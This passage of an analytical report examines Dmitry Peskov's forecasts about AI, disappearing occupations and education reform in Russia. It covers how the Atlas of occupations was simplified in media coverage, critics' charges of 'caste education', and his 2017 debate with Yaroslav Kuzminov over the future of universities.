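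He also leaves out the reasons for restricting a model. A government may want to keep it from people who would use it to break into computer systems or make weapons, and that could justify some inequality. If restricting access to advanced models creates castes, as he argues, a Russian ban on foreign models would create them too.

"Caste" seems too strong a word. People are born into a caste and cannot easily leave it, whereas a person can learn to use AI better, and a new open model can change who has access within a week. The word would fit if early advantages kept growing, for example if people with the best models earned enough to keep buying better ones and to pay for their children's education. That could happen, but Peskov offered no evidence that it is.

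Skill in commanding AI may itself become obsolete quickly. People once needed carefully worded instructions to get good results, but newer models work much better with ordinary requests. Knowing what is worth asking for and noticing when an answer is wrong should remain useful for longer. Both depend on knowing the subject. That favours a solid general education over courses in using the latest tool, and Peskov is probably right on this point.

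### Can everyone become a creator?

Probably not everyone can be a creator, if that means making original things for a living. The number of such jobs depends on what customers and employers will pay for, and AI can now supply much creative work cheaply. Kapelyushnikov estimates that about half of Russian jobs have no significant exposure to generative AI, so a large part of the workforce fits neither of Peskov's categories. Bricklayers, for example, don't operate AI models and don't need to become inventors to avoid doing so.

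Peskov's emphasis on responsibility suggests a more achievable meaning of agency. A nurse who overrules a mistaken AI recommendation, and answers for doing so, has agency in his sense without creating anything. Most people could learn to do this. Whether they get to do it depends on their employers, and schools cannot change that. A worker who must approve 200 AI decisions an hour is formally responsible for them but has no time to judge them.

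### Putin's version

Putin made a similar remark in Novosibirsk in August 2026, at a meeting with young teachers and students. According to NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking*, he said AI could divide people into an intellectual elite and those who "just press buttons and don't think about anything", whose grey matter would gradually shrink. On 5 October he said Russia must not let such a division arise, RT reported.

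Peskov and Putin both foresee a small group that directs AI and a larger one that depends on it. But in Putin's version everyone has access to AI, and which group people end up in depends on whether they have learned to think. He did not blame foreign governments in either remark. His view is closer to what Peskov said about chess players in 2020 than to what Peskov said about access in July 2026.

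Peskov may have influenced the president, since he represents him on this subject and had spoken a month earlier. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because similar warnings were common in Russia that year. Vesti had already run headlines in which the businessman Vladimir Potanin said people must not hand human decisions to AI, and Senator Alexei Pushkov called for AI laws to protect the population from dehumanisation.

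### Has he called people obsolete?

None of the statements in the table describes human beings as obsolete. The Atlas applied its "retired" label to occupations, and in 2019 Peskov was talking about universities that might not survive. His harshest remark, in 2020, was that people could degrade to the level of a "dumb" AI, but he was warning about bad habits that people can avoid. In July 2026 he explicitly rejected the goal of replacing people.

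Much of what worries him has also stayed the same. The "cannibalistic" scenario of 2019 was already about a few institutions gaining from digital technology at the expense of the rest. Yanykina's slides, probably from 2021, list mass layoffs and the stratification of society among the risks of AI. Those were her words, but they show that the idea was familiar in an organisation whose board he chaired.

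He is more likely to have changed his mind about AI itself. In December 2020 he said that AI could not have creative potential, because it invents only by combining and processing scenarios. He also forecast that AI would not rival people for 70 to 100 years. He was answering a question about threats, so he may have been thinking of a hostile machine more than a capable one. If he meant ability, the forecast was badly wrong, because AI already rivals skilled people in a good deal of intellectual work, including programming. His point about creativity is harder to test, because much human invention also consists of combining existing ideas.

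By 2026 he thought access to the best models was important enough to determine a person's place in the world. This does not strictly contradict what he said in 2020, since a tool can be very valuable without being creative. But he probably would not have talked about castes if he still thought of AI mainly as a chess opponent and a navigation service.

There is less evidence that his focus has moved from jobs to agency. All the evidence from the generative AI period comes from one talk, and the organisers chose the role of the person as its subject. He would probably have spoken about agency there even if he still expected every occupation on the Atlas list to disappear.

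## How have Russian media, schools and critics received his forecasts?

Some journalists reduced the forecasts to lists of jobs that would disappear, leaving out qualifications that made the predictions easier to defend. At least one university used the Atlas to start a debate with its students. Most of the critics who name Peskov are education researchers and philosophers. In 2014 two of them accused his education project of creating castes, twelve years before he warned of castes himself. They found real weaknesses in the project but had much less evidence that anyone intended to create castes.

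### How the Atlas became a list of doomed jobs

The Croatian job site MojPosao credits its story about the Atlas to the news site Danas.hr, which relied on Ruski vjesnik, a Croatian-language publication about Russia. The story mentions Skolkovo but not Peskov or ASI. The Tambov State University slides reproduce several Atlas entries in Russian, which readers can compare with the Croatian version.

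| Occupation | Atlas entry | MojPosao's version |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Will disappear "in their present form", while the management of archives moves online | Not needed in the near future |
| Journalist | AI able to do 95% of media tasks in 20 years, leaving people with original, personal writing | Disappears after 2020 |
| Copywriter | Programs can already write texts of medium quality | Could disappear by 2020 |

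The Croatian story changed the librarian entry most. The Atlas team expected librarians' work to continue in another form, but the story said only that the profession would disappear. On journalists, it left out the 20-year period and the work that would remain. It also said that Skolkovo had based the Atlas on the investment plans of leading Russian companies. Investment plans sound like a much firmer basis than a series of workshops, because a company with such a plan may already have committed money.

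The journalists were only partly at fault. The Tomsk school handout also sorts occupations by whether they will disappear after 2020, so this heading probably came from the Atlas itself. Newspapers usually copy a blunt heading even when the entry under it is careful. MojPosao at least kept the team's condition about wars and cataclysms.

Peskov's work on education received similar treatment. In August 2013 the magazine Russian Reporter covered ASI's forecast under the headline "School is not needed tomorrow" (Tarasevich and Konstantinov, *Школа завтра не нужна*), and the line below gave the period as 15 to 30 years. According to the introduction, people would study throughout their lives, a billion students could listen to one professor, and pupils would get marks for playing the computer game Civilization. A forecast of lifelong study is nearly the opposite of the headline. The magazine's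 science staff also chose the trends "on the basis of" ASI's forecast, so readers could not easily tell which ideas were ASI's and which were the magazine's.

State-owned outlets have mostly carried short reports of his remarks. TASS based its December 2020 headline on his 70-year forecast rather than his more unusual worry about people's own thinking. TASS, Vesti and Rossiyskaya Gazeta routinely relay what officials say without testing it, so their coverage is evidence that he was important enough to quote, but not that Russian journalists agreed with him.

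### How teachers and universities used it

The Tambov lecturer presented the Atlas as open to debate, following most of the entries in the slides with the question "Do you agree?" The chosen occupations include copywriter, librarian, journalist and lecturer, which suggests an audience in the humanities. According to the lecturer entry, only people with unique knowledge or a gift for performance will eventually give lectures, so whoever presented it was inviting students to judge a forecast about the presenter's own job.

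The same slides include new occupations, including the "network doctor", whom the Atlas describes as a first-class diagnostician working online. But the Atlas also lists diagnosticians among its retired professions. A student who saw both entries could reasonably conclude that the team expected diagnosis to move online and had renamed the job.

Eduard Galazhinsky, rector of Tomsk State University, took the forecasts more literally. Evzrezov (2015) quotes him in *О форсайте российского образования* ("On the foresight of Russian education") crediting ASI with identifying the trends that would change teaching. Galazhinsky said that brain chips were expected to become widespread by 2030, and that a leading university could not stand aside from such changes. His university became a partner in Global Education Futures, an international foresight project that Pavel Luksha started. Brain implants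 are still experimental and used by a small number of patients, so the implant forecast was a poor reason to join, though the university may have had better ones.

None of this shows how many schools used the list of retired professions, or whether any pupil chose a different career because of it. Discussing the list in a lecture hall probably did little harm, but a careers adviser who presented it as fact to a 15-year-old could have done more.

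### How HSE researchers look for future occupations

In May 2020 Vera Maltseva of HSE's Institute of Education compared the Atlas with other ways of finding promising occupations. Her slides separate occupations that are in demand from occupations of the future. The first are already growing in the national economy, or employers say they need them. The second barely exist in the country yet, but are growing abroad or should grow worldwide. She matched five methods to these two meanings:

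| Method | What it finds | Russian example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting employment | Occupations in demand | Existing forecasts only extrapolated |
| Counting job advertisements | Occupations in demand | Individual job sites |
| Asking employers | Occupations in demand | A 2019 survey of 27,000 organisations, which found 1,000 manual occupations |
| Extrapolating world trends | Occupations of the future | HSE's own 2019 list of 37 highly skilled occupations |
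| Foresight | Occupations of the future | The 2020 Atlas, with 350 new occupations |

The method strongly affects which jobs a forecast favours. Maltseva found that surveys and advertisements favour mid-skilled jobs, because they reflect the current economy. Lists of future occupations favour highly skilled jobs, because new technology tends to complement that kind of work. In her American examples, nurses came first in a count of 2018 job advertisements, while AI specialists led LinkedIn's list for 2019. Office secretary, which the Atlas team had listed as a disappearing occupation, came fifth in the count of advertisements.

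A teenager who wants a job in three years therefore needs a different list than a ministry planning courses for 2035 does. Maltseva compared ways to find promising occupations, so she did not test the Atlas's list of disappearing ones. An employment forecast would be the most natural test, because it can show an occupation shrinking as well as growing. But she noted that Russia had no output forecast covering every industry, which an employment forecast would have to be based on.

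Her colleague Alexander Sidorkin was more sympathetic to foresight. In *Форсайт «Global Education Futures»*, a set of slides about Luksha's international project, Sidorkin (2017) asked why respected people were forced to resort to "science fiction". He answered that extending present trends no longer worked for long-term planning, that the labour market was unpredictable, and that a society without jobs was a real possibility. This is a fair defence of imagining several futures, but a weaker one of putting dates on one of them, because an unpredictable labour market makes such dates less reliable. HSE was also not a neutral observer, since Evzrezov lists its Institute of Education among the project's partners.

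### The "Education 2030" dispute

The "Education 2030" foresight project applied the workshop method to schools and universities. *Образование к 2030 и 2035 гг* ("Education by 2030 and 2035"; Okladnikova, 2021) reports that Peskov gave a public lecture in December 2013 on three years of this work, which had involved 1,000 experts. The project's forecast included online courses, computer games as a teaching method, and an AI textbook called the Diamond Primer that would act as a personal tutor.

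In *«Образование 2030»* (2014), Boris Mayer and Denis Evzrezov of Novosibirsk State Pedagogical University analysed talks by Peskov and a Skolkovo colleague and concluded that the project would create "caste education". One group would run things and receive lifelong educational support. The other, the "people of one button", would learn to use ready-made services but not to choose.

The phrase "people of one button" is best credited to these critics, since no speech in which Peskov used it has been found. They put it in quotation marks after "so-called", so they may have heard it in a talk. The 2014 abstract describes two castes, while Okladnikova, citing the same two critics, lists three.

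The worry behind the phrase applies even if nobody planned a caste system. As Okladnikova summarises the pair's argument, good teaching in person would become expensive, and people who could not afford it would be left with cheap online teaching. If that happened, parents' income would decide which kind a child received, and the division could pass from one generation to the next. The third part of their critique concerns private elite education replacing state education. A government could cause this by cutting school budgets, even if it sincerely believed online courses were just as good.

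Peskov does not seem to have replied to Mayer and Evzrezov. He came closest in a July 2017 debate with HSE's rector, Yaroslav Kuzminov, which the journal Voprosy Obrazovaniya published as *Какое будущее ждет университеты* ("What future awaits universities"). He said that only about 5% of people could set goals for themselves, and compared universities that merely keep young people occupied to left-luggage offices. But he called the division unfortunate and said that education's most important task was to motivate the majority. One of the new kinds of university he proposed was for the 80% who were not interested in studying.

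Peskov was describing a division he wanted to reduce, though his language made the critics' suspicion understandable. He attributed the 5% figure to "experience and statistics" but cited no study. The figure matters because a government that believes most people cannot set their own goals may stop trying to teach them how.

Other critics went further. Okladnikova wrote that ASI was in practice working towards a caste society run by AI by 2035. She also claimed that the new school system would assign every citizen a social role for life, citing an article from RIA Katyusha, a conservative campaigning news site. The historian Olga Chetverikova teaches at MGIMO, where Peskov once worked. Her *Скрытые угрозы российского проекта «Цифровая школа»* (2019) attacked Moscow's "digital school" as destructive to traditional education and gave special attention to the foresight and the organisations lobbying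 for it. According to Okladnikova, Chetverikova believed that the government's national education project officially approved what Peskov and Luksha wanted, behind vague, scientific-sounding language.

The foresight may well have influenced policy, since ASI existed partly to do that. But Okladnikova also says that the World Bank, HSE and others had been producing similar reform plans since 1997. If so, the national project could resemble the foresight without having come from it. She also appears to give Peskov a Skolkovo post that his colleague held.

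Okladnikova's best objection is much more modest. Peskov argued in his presentation that because some industries had become ten times as efficient, education had to do the same. She points out that he gave no evidence for the industrial figure and no way to measure efficiency in education. Even with good evidence, the conclusion would not follow, because a factory can make ten times as many parts per worker without children learning to read ten times as fast. No reply to this objection from Peskov or Luksha is known.

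### Does foresight describe a future or promote one?

Evzrezov argued that the foresight team had confused cause and effect. Companies design gadgets to sell, people get used to them, and forecasters then announce that these habits require a new kind of school. On this view, the trend is partly the result of marketing, and a government that adapts to it is helping the companies. Evzrezov also thought that the internet had made knowledge easier to store and pass on but had not changed how people create it, so it should supplement ordinary teaching.

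In the second part of their 2014 critique, Mayer and Evzrezov compared the foresight to a "cargo cult", meaning that it copied the outward form of a successful system without what made it work. They also feared that Russia would lose its "educational sovereignty" to global online courses. University 2035 later took up technological sovereignty, so his critics were no longer alone in this concern.

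Some philosophers do not regard influencing the future as a misuse of foresight. Smirnov, in *Форсайт* (2014), distinguishes foresight as a forecast from foresight as social engineering, and Pirozhkova (2019), in *Форсайт («Foresight») как форма социального проектирования*, examines it as a form of social design. Peskov would probably accept this view. In the 2017 debate he referred to "people who design the future" and said that his team treated universities as objects to be redesigned. But while people can check a forecast by waiting, they need to debate a design, and know who benefits from it, before anyone carries it out.

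Rozhdestvenskaya (2025) is less hostile in her Moscow State University thesis, *Современная методология прогнозирования развития системы образования*, but concludes that nobody can say exactly how well foresight predicts changes in education. She found that education projects rarely use quantitative methods, and recommends more mathematical modelling and more attention to the participants' own interests. The Atlas workshops could have benefited from such modelling.

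Evzrezov also objected that Russia was trying to rebuild its industry while giving its children a post-industrial education. Peskov conceded much of this in 2017. He said that the better Russia trained people for the existing economy, the less chance it had of building a digital one, and he included himself among the strategists caught in this contradiction. He wanted to favour the new economy. That is reasonable if the change comes quickly, but students who graduate before it does would be less prepared for the jobs that exist.

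### What Kuzminov and Peskov disagreed about

Kuzminov agreed with much of Peskov's forecast, including constant changes in skills and more competition from online courses. But he objected to Peskov's description of universities as tools with no value in themselves. He said a university was a community with its own agency, and that treating it only as an object was "wrong and dangerous". He argued that reforms fail when planners ignore the people who have to carry them out. A teacher who gets a pay rise along with two hours of daily paperwork may well resist the whole programme.

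He also had some evidence that existing staff can change. He said about 15% of HSE's lecturers had published in leading English-language journals seven years earlier, and two thirds had by 2017. Some of the increase came from replacing staff, but other lecturers responded to pay that rewarded research. Peskov preferred to build new model units inside old universities and put a management company above them.

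They also disagreed about degrees. Peskov said that no employer asked WorldSkills champions which college they had attended, and that the best specialists now learned outside universities. Kuzminov replied that ordinary employers were not hiring champions and had found that graduates usually understood the job better and learned faster. Kuzminov had the better argument here, because most hiring does not involve such exceptional candidates.

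Peskov also told the audience that the Atlas had looked radical in 2011 but now seemed conservative, because many changes were happening faster than his team had expected. For most of the occupations with deadlines, change was slower than expected.

He was more cautious about retraining. He said that existing courses for experienced workers did not work at all in the digital economy, and that nobody knew whether Russia could retrain people quickly and well. He had seen no statistics that answered this, even as ASI was preparing to set up University 2035.
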